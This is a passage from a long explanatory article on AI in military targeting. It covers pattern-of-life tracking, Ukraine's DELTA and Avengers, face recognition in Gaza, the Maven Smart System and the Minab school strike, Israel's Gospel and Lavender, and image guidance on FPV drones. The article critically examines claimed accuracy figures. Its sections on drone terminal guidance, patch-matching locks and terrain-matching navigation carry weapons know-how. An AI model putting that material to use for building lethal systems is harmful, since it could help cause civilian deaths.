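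Analysts combine many tracks into a "pattern of life", which can include where a person sleeps, which route a vehicle usually takes and who stops at the same house. Software can group the stops, count the visits and flag departures from the routine. Scott Herman of the satellite company Maxar Intelligence says in SPIE's *Satellite warriors* that "anomalies make money", and gives the example of tanks leaving their garrison. Photographs of Cuba in 1962 showed missile trailers under canvas, and the layout of the sites helped interpreters recognise them. Another specialist interviewed for *Satellite warriors* therefore goes too far in claiming that Washington had no picture of a missile and relied entirely on pattern of life.

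Households have more varied routines than garrisons do. Someone who visits a fighter's home every evening may be another fighter, a brother or a gas deliveryman, and the track is the same in each case. Planners also use patterns of life to judge when civilians will be out of a building, so a mistaken pattern can lead them to attack at the wrong time as well as suspect the wrong person.

Tracking errors matter less when analysts study large groups than when they follow individuals. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) describes a model that Talia Beech first developed to study how many endangered birds there are and where they concentrate. NATO staff are now helping to build it into Ukraine's DELTA system to show the density and direction of Russian activity. Beech says it doesn't track individuals. Mistaking one Russian truck for another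 in the same column doesn't change the column's size or heading, but it would ruin a record of one driver's movements.

### From city-sized cameras to satellites and small drones

In the 2000s, the US armed forces began trying to film whole towns at once. The best-known result was Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras that the Air Force mounted on Reaper drones and sent to Afghanistan in 2011. The first version covered roughly 16 square kilometres at about two frames a second. At that rate, a car doing 50 kilometres an hour moves 7 metres between frames, more than its own length, so in dense traffic, matching it to the nearest detection in the next frame could easily pick out the car behind. An Air Force test unit had judged the system not operationally effective shortly before it deployed.

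ARGUS-IS, a camera built for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, combined the output of 368 mobile-phone camera chips into a single image of 1.8 billion pixels. At 15 centimetres per pixel, the image covers about 40 square kilometres. A car 4.5 metres long spans 30 pixels, and a person half a metre wide spans about 3. The Air Force used the design in the second version of its Gorgon Stare surveillance system in 2014. Analysts could replay the recording to trace the people behind a roadside bomb, but if a track switched to a different car or person, it could lead them to the wrong house.

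These cameras needed a large aircraft circling for hours, which was possible over Afghanistan because the Taliban had little air defence. In Ukraine such an aircraft would be an easy target near the front, so armies there rely on satellites to watch wide areas and large numbers of small drones to see detail.

Maxar says in *RAPID OPERATIONAL GEOINT* that its enlarged constellation will be able to photograph some areas up to 15 times a day at about 30 centimetres per pixel. If all 15 passes were evenly spaced over twelve hours of daylight, they would be 48 minutes apart, and a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour would cover 48 kilometres between pictures. Even at that rate, satellites of this kind are much better at detecting change than at following one vehicle, and linking a truck in two successive pictures is closer to re-identification than to tracking.

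People could never look at all of this imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Maxar's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from the company's satellites. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. Maxar sells imagery and software to search it, so it had an interest in giving a large number, but the conclusion would hold even if the true figure were a tenth as large. CSIS also reports that some US drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage.

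### DELTA and Avengers

Ukraine provides the largest public example of software that analyses live military video. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka started DELTA in 2014 and 2015 as a digital map on which people entered Russian positions. Too few of them verified the entries, and errors accumulated until commanders struggled to tell which equipment was really there, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war*. DELTA had about 50 registered users when Russia invaded in February 2022. It now has more than 200,000, and in August 2025 the defence minister authorised it for every level of the forces.

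Drone crews stream their video into a DELTA module called Vezha, where crews, artillery units and command posts can watch it together. The Avengers detection software runs inside Vezha and marks enemy equipment in the streams. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says this speeds up operators' decisions and reduces mistakes caused by fatigue, which is plausible, since few people can stay alert while watching treetops for eight hours. The ministry's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* reports that Avengers detects 12,000 items of enemy equipment a week in video from drones and fixed cameras.

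That figure may count detections rather than separate vehicles. If three drones film the same tank on the same day, the software has to recognize it as the same tank to avoid counting it three times. The ministry doesn't explain whether or how it removes such duplicates. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, has given a far vaguer figure of thousands of potential targets a month.

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's figures for video are also hard to reconcile. In 2025 a deputy minister, Yurii Myronenko, said in the ministry's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* that fixed-wing drones along the front produced more than 50,000 streams a month. In August 2026 the ministry said its detection software processes more than 100,000 a month. But *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, also from the ministry, reports that DELTA carries more than 75,000 streams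 a day, or about 2.25 million a month. If all these figures count the same kind of stream, the software examines fewer than one in twenty. The rest may come from small attack drones whose pilots are already watching, or the ministry may count streams in different ways.

Troops also add more than 8 million objects to DELTA's map every month, about three a second. Nobody could recheck that many by hand, so if people accept the software's detections too readily, the early problem of unverified entries could return on a much larger scale.

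*Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives the ministry's best-known performance figures, which date from 2025. It reports that Avengers can identify 70 per cent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single item in 2.2 seconds. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, puts the time at "as little as 2" seconds, which suggests a best case. Modern detectors need only milliseconds to process a frame, so the 2.2 seconds presumably includes sending the video, waiting for a processor and confirming the object over several frames.

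In August 2026 the ministry again gave a figure of 70 per cent, this time for "all enemy targets". The training set by then included infantry, who are much harder to detect than tanks. The ministry described no test on either occasion, so there is no way to tell whether the software kept the same score on a harder task or somebody reused a familiar number.

It also gave no false-alarm rate. Two versions of the software could each find 70 of 100 enemy vehicles in view but differ greatly in how many false alarms they raise. A version with 90 per cent precision would draw 78 boxes, 8 of them wrong, while one with 20 per cent precision would draw 350, 280 of them wrong. Operators could work quickly with the first version. With the second, they would spend most of their time dismissing tractors and burnt-out hulks, or would stop checking properly.

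It is also unclear which vehicles make up the other 30 per cent. If the software misses vehicles at random, a second drone flying over the same ground should cut the misses to about 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3), but if it misses the same well-hidden vehicles every time, the second drone adds almost nothing. The 70 per cent can only refer to vehicles that somebody knew about, so a tank that both the software and the people who marked the test video overlooked would not count as a miss.

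### Matching a face with a list

Face recognition can name a person who is already on file, which none of the methods described so far can do. The software finds a face in the picture, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and converts it into a list of numbers, much as in re-identification. It then compares that list with the list for each photograph in a database and reports a match when the similarity exceeds a threshold.

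Checking whether a traveller matches the photograph in their own passport takes one comparison. Searching a wanted list takes thousands, and each is another chance of a false match. If the chance per comparison is f and the list has N entries, then for someone who isn't on it:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

If a very good system has an f of one in a million and searches a list of 10,000 wanted people, it will wrongly flag about 1 per cent of the people who are not on the list. That is about 1,000 people if 100,000 of them walk through a military checkpoint. If 100 wanted people also pass through and the system recognises 90, only about 8 per cent of the people it flags are wanted. These numbers are invented, but the problem appears in any search for a few people in a large crowd.

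These calculations also assume good images. An adult face is about 15 centimetres wide, which is 3 pixels in drone video at 5 centimetres per pixel. To get 60 pixels across the face, the camera has to zoom in until the whole frame is less than 5 metres across. People fleeing a bombardment are also likely to have dust, bandages, injuries or weight loss that make their faces look less like their identity photographs.

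### Gaza, the West Bank and Ukraine

On 23 November 2023 the UN's humanitarian office reported that Israeli soldiers ordered displaced Palestinians in Gaza to show identity papers and undergo "what appears to be a facial recognition scan". The Lieber Institute at West Point quotes this in an analysis of Israel's systems. According to The Intercept (2024), the New York Times reported in March 2024 that the facial recognition programme used software from the Israeli company Corsight and the face search in Google Photos, a consumer product. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, ran the programme, and the tools could reportedly pick out faces in crowds and in grainy drone footage.

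According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* (2026), the same New York Times report found that the software had mistaken civilians for suspected militants and that soldiers had wrongly detained them. The Times of Israel's *IDF uploaded millions of photos of Palestinians to Amazon’s AI face scanner* summarises a second New York Times report, from April 2025, which attributed some errors to obscured faces and again described soldiers arresting and interrogating civilians. These accounts rest largely on insiders' testimony. They make it likely that soldiers wrongly detained civilians, but outsiders can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many people the army scanned and how many it held by mistake.

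In November 2026 the Guardian reported, based on leaked documents, that an Israeli military department called Rolling Stone had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in the first months of the war. The department told Amazon in early 2024 that it wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, the company's image-analysis service. Ta Nea's *Ο ισραηλινός στρατός ανέβασε 3,5 εκατ. φωτογραφίες Παλαιστινίων στο cloud της Amazon* (2026) notes that Rolling Stone was still exploring face recognition at the time and that it is unclear whether the photographs came from the Gaza checkpoints, qualifications that many headlines left out. However, a military source said that the army used Amazon's cloud because of the very large volume of checkpoint images. Israel also used Rekognition early in the war to look for the hostages that Hamas took on 7 October 2023.

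The army told the Guardian it would not comment on services related to operational needs. Amazon described its meetings with Israeli soldiers as routine customer contact and said it cannot see what customers run in its cloud, according to UA.News' *Israel uploaded 3.5 million photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. In these replies, neither the army nor Amazon denied the upload or addressed how soldiers were supposed to check a match before detaining someone.

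Face recognition is older and more routine in the West Bank than in Gaza. Israel controls the population registries of both territories, which gave its Rolling Stone system millions of photographs taken for identity documents. Sources told the Guardian that these photographs were regularly used by face recognition programs, including Blue Wolf, a phone app that soldiers in the West Bank use to look people up. Global Voices' *Israel is using surveillance technology to subjugate and target Palestinians* (2024) describes a related app, White Wolf, that lets Israeli settlers search the database of Palestinians. Amnesty International says that the surveillance keeps Palestinians under constant observation and supports discriminatory policing. This objection would apply even if every match were correct, because Palestinians must supply a photograph to get an identity card.

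The best-documented use of face recognition in Ukraine began in March 2022, when the US company Clearview AI gave the government free access to a search engine built on billions of photographs from the internet, including many from the Russian social network VKontakte. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that officials used it to identify dead Russian soldiers and inform their families. A false match could lead officials to tell a family that a living son was dead, or to arrest the wrong person at a checkpoint. Clearview's chief executive said that nobody should use the search as the sole means of identification.

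### Is the technology mature?

Pierson argues that American institutions are holding back the use of computer vision on aerial and satellite imagery. She explicitly excludes face recognition and the monitoring of whole populations from her claim. Analysts at US agencies, she writes, still scan pictures by hand although software can do the first pass. She blames secrecy rules, procurement that freezes a model on the day it is approved, the lack of any single official in charge, and professional pride. The agencies train and reward analysts for their own judgement, so analysts treat the software as advice even when it outperforms them.

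Pierson presents China as a rival that has moved faster. In the South China Sea, it combines satellite images, coastal sensors and ships' radio transponders to follow vessels and flag unusual loitering or new construction. She argues that the system can give an earlier warning without classifying every ship correctly. This is her best example, but it is also an easy case for computer vision because ships are large, they stand out against water, and most of them broadcast their identity.

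Her remedy is to make software the default for the first look and to require a justification for scanning by hand. She compares this to radiology, where software can mark a possible tumour and the doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis. But a hospital often learns later whether a scan was misread, because the patient comes back. An army may never discover a launcher its software missed, and a strike on a truck may destroy most of the evidence of what it was carrying.

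Pierson reports no error rates for any fielded system, so her paper offers little support for calling the technology mature in general. Her case is good for counting ships and spotting new buildings, but weaker for targeting, where she concedes that labels are a problem. As she says, secrecy rules that prevent retraining are an institutional obstacle, but they also leave the unit in the field with a worse detector. If Ukraine's 70 per cent detection rate is typical and analysts look only where the software has drawn a box, they will never see three in ten targets.

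## From a detection to a strike order

An analyst who accepts the box around the truck has agreed only that the truck looks like a launcher. Somebody still has to decide that it is a target, choose a weapon and order the strike. In the US armed forces, staff now do much of this in the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for Project Maven. It is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve. People also use "Maven" for the whole Pentagon programme, including its detectors, so a mistake attributed to "Maven" could be in a detector, a database or Palantir's platform.

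### The launcher on a Maven screen

Suppose the drone above the valley sends its video to Maven. A computer vision detector finds the truck and marks it with a yellow box on an analyst's screen. The analyst then confirms or corrects the label. CSIS describes this check as quick and straightforward, but that describes how the controls work and doesn't show how closely anyone looks at the picture.

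Next, the platform puts the truck on a map with data about the area from other sources, such as radar returns, intercepted radio signals and written intelligence. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to its version by 2024. This data integration would be useful even without a detector. Drew Cukor, Maven's first head, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

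Combining sources can strengthen the evidence for a label. If a missile unit's radio is transmitting from the same row of trees, that supports identifying the truck as a launcher. But if staff can locate the signal only to within 200 metres, it may come from another vehicle. The sources also differ in age. The video is live, while the record of a building across the road may be ten years old, and both appear on the same map.

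Once staff are satisfied, they enter the truck as a target, and an algorithm proposes ways to strike it and ranks them. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The algorithm might rank a drone that can fire in two minutes above a jet that needs nine. It compares aircraft and weapons and doesn't analyze the image, so it can't take the clinic beside the road into account unless someone has recorded it.

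An officer then authorises the strike or forwards the file for further approval, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. The order goes out from the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. The transfers were slow, but each may have given someone a chance to notice a mistake.

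Analysts use images again after the strike, to assess the damage. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a July 2026 CNN report by Cohen, describes three stages of this assessment. The first two cover basic questions such as whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). An assessment that wrongly lists the launcher as intact could therefore quickly lead to a second strike.

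### What the language model does

Since late 2024, Maven has also included a large language model, the type of software behind chatbots. The model was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since ordered its suppliers to remove in a dispute over permitted uses. According to CSIS, the model mainly lets users ask questions in ordinary language and looks for patterns over time in thousands of detections that the vision software has already made. It works mostly on text and records, so it may never process the drone's picture of the truck.

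Published accounts differ on Claude's role in choosing targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says that Claude scans and summarises documents. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) says that it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

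These accounts may be less contradictory than they look. If an officer asks for the twenty most important missile sites in a province and the model returns a ranked list from existing records, it influences which targets the officer considers first and which ones nobody reaches that day, even though it hasn't created any. If the model also drafts the legal justification, the officer may read a fluent argument for the strike before seeing the evidence. Public sources don't establish how often officers used Maven in this way.

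### From Google to a permanent programme

The Pentagon first worked with Google on Project Maven's image analysis. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's part in the business of war. Google withdrew that year, and Palantir replaced it soon afterwards.

The programme also grew well beyond drone video. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue called the war in Ukraine its "laboratory". Vision of Humanity reports that the version the United States provided there gave Ukrainian commanders a clearer picture of the battlefield, but left out sensitive information and the most advanced functions and did not provide precise targeting data. In 2022 the Pentagon divided responsibility for Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over the imagery work, including the detectors, while the Pentagon's AI office paid for the Maven Smart System's licences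 and managed its text functions. NATO bought its own version in March 2025.

On 9 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record, a formally approved purchase with its own place in the budget. He also moved its oversight to the AI office. Vision of Humanity dates the program-of-record status to 2023, but that date probably refers to the geospatial agency's computer-vision work on Maven. For the 2027 financial year, the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related system for coordinating fire.

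The number of Maven users is less certain than the money. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir, its supplier, claims that the number has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS estimates that there are now roughly 80,000 by assuming that this doubling continued.

### What the throughput figures measure

The best-known evidence for Maven's productivity comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has held since 2020. An assessment of the 2023–2024 exercises, which CSIS quotes, found that roughly 20 people using Maven could perform as well as the targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

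This result would be striking even if the true saving were much smaller. But it compares 20 people in an exercise with 2,000 fighting a war, with real civilians and an enemy trying to hide. The figure of 20 also covers only the targeting cell, and apparently leaves out the people who labelled images, trained the detectors and kept the data connections working. Pierson says that the exercises sharply reduced the time and staff needed for targeting while complying with legal and policy limits. She doesn't say how many of the targets were wrong, although an exercise is one of the few settings where organisers could count them, since they know what they put on the range.

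The corps also set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people split them evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision. According to Vision of Humanity, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, "seemingly confirmed" during the Iran war that his forces had reached the goal. But in the remark it quotes, Cooper said only that processes that used to take hours or days now took seconds. He didn't say how many decisions his forces made, and a "process" could be as simple as finding a document.

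The main figure from combat is the number of targets struck, not the number of decisions made. In the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, an average of just over 40 an hour. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed, but doesn't say which earlier campaign it used as the baseline. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft, missiles and bases a force has ready, which better software doesn't increase.

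Staff didn't find all those targets that day. According to Albergotti, the United States has compiled Centcom's list of targets for possible wars over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war. Klare cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first day's total was about three times that average, as one would expect if planners began with a prepared list.

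Nobody has published the share of the first day's targets that came from that list. Military Times, again citing the Washington Post, says the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Maven with Claude "suggested" roughly 1,000 targets. Both figures could include known buildings that needed fresh coordinates or a place in the day's order. Producing coordinates for a naval base on file since 2010 is much easier than finding a hidden launcher.

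In her book *Project Maven*, the journalist Katrina Manson quotes one unnamed official at the geospatial agency, who credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Together, these gains would cut a five-hour task to six minutes, but only if both tools sped up the same work. Suppose a strike takes 100 minutes, with 60 spent searching video, 20 reading reports, and 20 on approval and the weapon's flight. Searching ten times faster would take 6 minutes and reading five times faster would take 4, but the last 20 minutes wouldn't change. The total would fall to 30 minutes, which is only about 3.3 times as fast.

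Computer vision may also be getting credit for what data integration achieved. If Cukor is right that analysts spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data, a system that cut that time by nine-tenths would let them work almost eight times as fast (100 ÷ 12.7) without any improvement in how they read images.

None of these figures measures how often a strike hit what its planners thought they were attacking. The Scarlet Dragon figure compares staff numbers, the official's multipliers measure speed, and the Iran total measures volume. More strikes can mean more mistakes even when the error rate falls. Planners who strike 100 targets with a 5 per cent error rate make 5 mistaken strikes, but they make 10 if they strike 1,000 targets with a 1 per cent error rate.

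CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it offers no error rates to support this. In April 2025, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon had yet to set concrete goals for the wider command network that Maven belongs to and track progress towards them.

### The school in Minab

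The sites US forces hit on the first day included Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The total of more than 1,000 presumably includes the school if staff had listed it as a target.

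The school had once been inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall was built between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. The Washington Post (2026) found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had its own website. But two people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told CNN that Centcom had created the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*).

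At least one analyst had noticed the change. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says the analyst flagged it in 2019 but nobody saw the note because the military's systems didn't exchange the information. Kaine (2026), a US senator writing to the defence secretary, says instead that the concerns "were not heeded" and that staff went on revalidating the school as a military target. Better links between databases might have delivered a lost note, but they wouldn't have helped if people had read it and done nothing.

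According to Harici, relaying CNN's reporting, the database used to develop targets also displayed automatic alerts when intelligence was out of date, and a target could go on the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. Cohen's sources say that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, people overrode a date check that worked as intended and did not require AI.

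Early reporting mostly attributed the error to people rather than AI. Investigators had asked whether AI models or other data software were to blame, but officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Klare quotes their description of it as "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, also blame the people who maintained the target list. They say the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, selected long in advance, whereas the military mainly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

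Klare also complicates this account by reporting that, according to Centcom's preliminary assessment, the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. People may have put the compound on the old list, and software may then have copied it to the list for the opening day. Klare calls AI's role in the strike unclear. More recently, the Straits Times reported that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed. "Over-reliance" could mean that staff trusted a ranking, or that they did not check recent images because the target was already on the screen. Outsiders cannot tell which without the investigators' report.

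There is no public evidence that a detector mislabelled the school. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60 per cent accuracy, but that figure probably has little to do with an old database entry for a building. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that it was "almost definitely" a strike on coordinates that someone had supplied, though he has no inside knowledge of the case. If he is right, the missile may have hit the location its planners chose.

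Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software could have spotted the new walls or found the school online. Whether computer vision would have spotted the walls depends on which images it compared. With the sun at 45 degrees, a wall 2 metres high casts a shadow about 7 pixels long in a sharp commercial satellite image. Software comparing a picture from 2012 with one from 2026 could well have flagged the wall. If it had compared pictures from 2024 and 2026, it would have found the same wall in both and reported no change. Even if the software had flagged the wall, someone would still have had to investigate why it was there, because a new wall doesn't identify a school.

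Human reviewers normally recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. According to Albergotti, they would request a pixel-by-pixel software comparison only if they had noticed something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab. Pierson advises nearly the opposite, with software checking the images first. Her approach might have helped at Minab if the software had had an old enough image for comparison and someone had followed up on the result.

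A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September 2026. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately. The mission concluded that US forces had acted recklessly, knowing of a substantial risk that they would hit a civilian object. This account differs from that of a forgotten database entry, but both could be true if someone connected a new report about the commander with an old record of the building.

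The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike on a sports centre in Lamerd that killed or injured 22 civilians. Centcom had said in March that US forces launched no strikes into the city that day. Critics have suggested that over-reliance on AI caused other civilian deaths in the war, but no published evidence connects software with the Lamerd strike.

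Most of the evidence that could settle these questions is secret. By early July the military hadn't ordered the third stage of damage assessment for Minab, according to Cohen, whose sources called the omission unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation from outside Centcom was meant to replace that stage. The investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April. More than 120 days after the strike, Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. In October, according to the Straits Times, senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

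### Gospel and Lavender

Israel had used software to propose targets on a large scale before the Iran war. Its army acknowledges using a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other physical targets. In November 2023, the army said on its website that the system helped produce targets "at a fast pace" and gave recommendations to a human analyst. According to Vision of Humanity, the analyst then passes an approved target to a more senior intelligence officer for confirmation.

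The Israeli army's claims for its target software raise the same problem as the American figures. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine it activated in the 2021 war produced 100 a day, about 730 times the earlier rate. But Kochavi was counting proposed targets, only half of which the army attacked, and he didn't say how many were correct. The army hasn't published a full list of the Gospel's inputs, so it is also unclear how much of the increase comes from analysing images.

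Lavender, the other well-known Israeli system, marks people. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described it in April 2024, based on testimony from six intelligence officers. According to their report, it gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one point it had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. The software had learned from data about known militants and looked for similar features in others, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

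Most of that is information about phones and relationships. Photographs may have been among the inputs, but a sharper camera or a better detector would do little to correct the score of a man who changed phones because his old one broke. Drone footage of the house where intelligence placed him couldn't show that he was a fighter, and often couldn't show that he was inside.

The officers said a check of several hundred cases had found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, and that the army then approved its wide use. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly. The cases checked may not have been representative, and the result depends on what the checkers counted as membership, since someone can have loose ties to Hamas without being a fighter. Officers also told the reporters they reviewed each name only briefly, in some cases for about 20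 seconds.

The Israeli army rejects this account. It told the Guardian in April 2024 that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of people soldiers could attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful.

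The two sides agree that a database existed and that analysts used it. They disagree partly about words, because a database that combines records and scores people could reasonably be called an AI system. But the officers' testimony and the army's statement also conflict on a question of fact, which is whether officers treated a high score as enough to approve a strike. Testimony from six witnesses with direct experience is substantial evidence that this happened in at least some units, but it can't establish how common it was across the army. The army has released no records that would settle it.

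### What is known about China

Far less is public about Chinese systems of this kind. The Pentagon's 2022 report on China's military describes a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which forces would use networks, big data and AI to find weak points in an enemy's military system and strike them. The aim resembles Maven's, but the report is an American description of a plan and doesn't show that a working system exists.

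Pierson goes further and says that rivals are already building AI-assisted sensing into command and control. She warns that in a future conflict, Chinese forces could detect troop movements across a whole theatre in near-real time while American commanders wait for human analysts.

China's public displays have focused more on unmanned vehicles than on how its military processes targets. At the 2024 Zhuhai air show, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a brigade of armoured vehicles and drones that it said AI would control. A broadcast in January 2026 showed one soldier operating 200 autonomous drones in a test by the Chinese military's National University of Defence Technology. Neither showed how Chinese officers would decide that a detected vehicle was a target, or how many detections they could check. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat record to compare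 with the figures from Iran and Gaza.

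## Image guidance on board the weapon

Once an officer has approved a strike on the launcher, a weapon still has to reach it. In Ukraine, that weapon is often a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries explosives and sends live video to its pilot's goggles. A pilot steering by hand needs a radio link until impact, but the link is most likely to fail near the end, when the drone drops behind hills or buildings and comes close to jammers, which drown out its signals with radio noise. With terminal guidance, a small onboard computer uses the drone's camera to steer it through this last part of the flight.

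### Following a marked object

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes an FPV drone guidance module that costs about $50 to $100. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, describes a demonstration in which the pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck and the module took control, with one program following the truck while another flew the drone.

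The simplest such software stores the patch of the image that the pilot marked. In each new frame, it compares the stored patch with the patches nearby, moves the square to the closest match, and turns the drone towards it. One way to compare two patches is to add up the differences in brightness between their pixels. For example, a patch three pixels wide might have values of 200, 50 and 200 for a dark truck between strips of bright grass. If the patch containing the truck has values of 190, 60 and 195 in the next frame, the differences are 10, 10 and 5, a total of 25. A patch of hedge with values of 120, 110 and 130 has a total difference of 210, so the square stays on the truck.

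This calculation works on anything with enough contrast, so the software doesn't need to recognise the object as a truck. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, distinguish basic systems of this kind, which need no training, from newer ones that use a trained network to recognise the type of object and keep tracking it in a cluttered scene. They report that the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, relies mainly on the simpler methods for the final strike because these are fast and predictable, though their source is the system's maker.

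The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a field test by another Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, in which an unarmed drone chased a car around farmland for half an hour. The pilot locked on, took his hands off the controller, and then steered the drone away just before it reached the windshield. When he turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, the option to lock on to that too briefly appeared on his screen. The newspaper notes that the test was easy because the car was slow and alone, in daylight, with no branches or power lines in the way.

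### How a lock goes wrong

The stored patch soon goes out of date. A truck that spans 10 pixels at 1,000 metres spans 100 at 100 metres, so the software has to keep replacing the patch. Each replacement can take in a little more of the background. If the square slips by a tenth of a pixel per frame, at 30 frames a second, it will have moved 30 pixels after ten seconds. By then the drone may be flying towards the roadside, even though the match has been excellent in every frame.

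Something like this may have happened to the Lancet-3, a Russian drone that circles over an area before diving at a target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The footage doesn't show why it turned.

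A lock can also jump to a similar object, much as a tracker can swap two trucks that go under trees together. Suppose the second truck comes out first, with readings of 195, 55 and 190. Its total difference from the stored patch is 20, smaller than the intended truck's 25, so the drone turns towards it. An analyst following the wrong truck on a screen may discover the mistake later, but the drone will hit it within seconds.

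Even a perfect lock can end in an attack that the pilot would no longer approve, because the pilot judged the scene at the moment of locking on. NORDA's early modules could fly the last 400 metres by themselves, and by summer 2025 the range had reached 2,000 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the shorter distance in 14 seconds and the longer one in 72. In 72 seconds a person can walk 100 metres, or a bus can pull up beside a targeted truck. The pilot can steer away if the link still works, but otherwise the drone continues towards the truck regardless of what is now next to it.

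Aim is also fairly rough, which can endanger people near the target. According to CSIS, drone operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit a tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point.

### Finding the way by matching the ground

Jamming blocks satellite navigation as well as pilots' radio links. Kostiuk and colleagues report that the accuracy of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. A drone can instead find its position by comparing its camera's view of the ground with stored satellite pictures of the route and choosing the best match. American cruise missiles matched pictures of the ground in the 1980s, but the equipment is now cheap enough for single-use drones.

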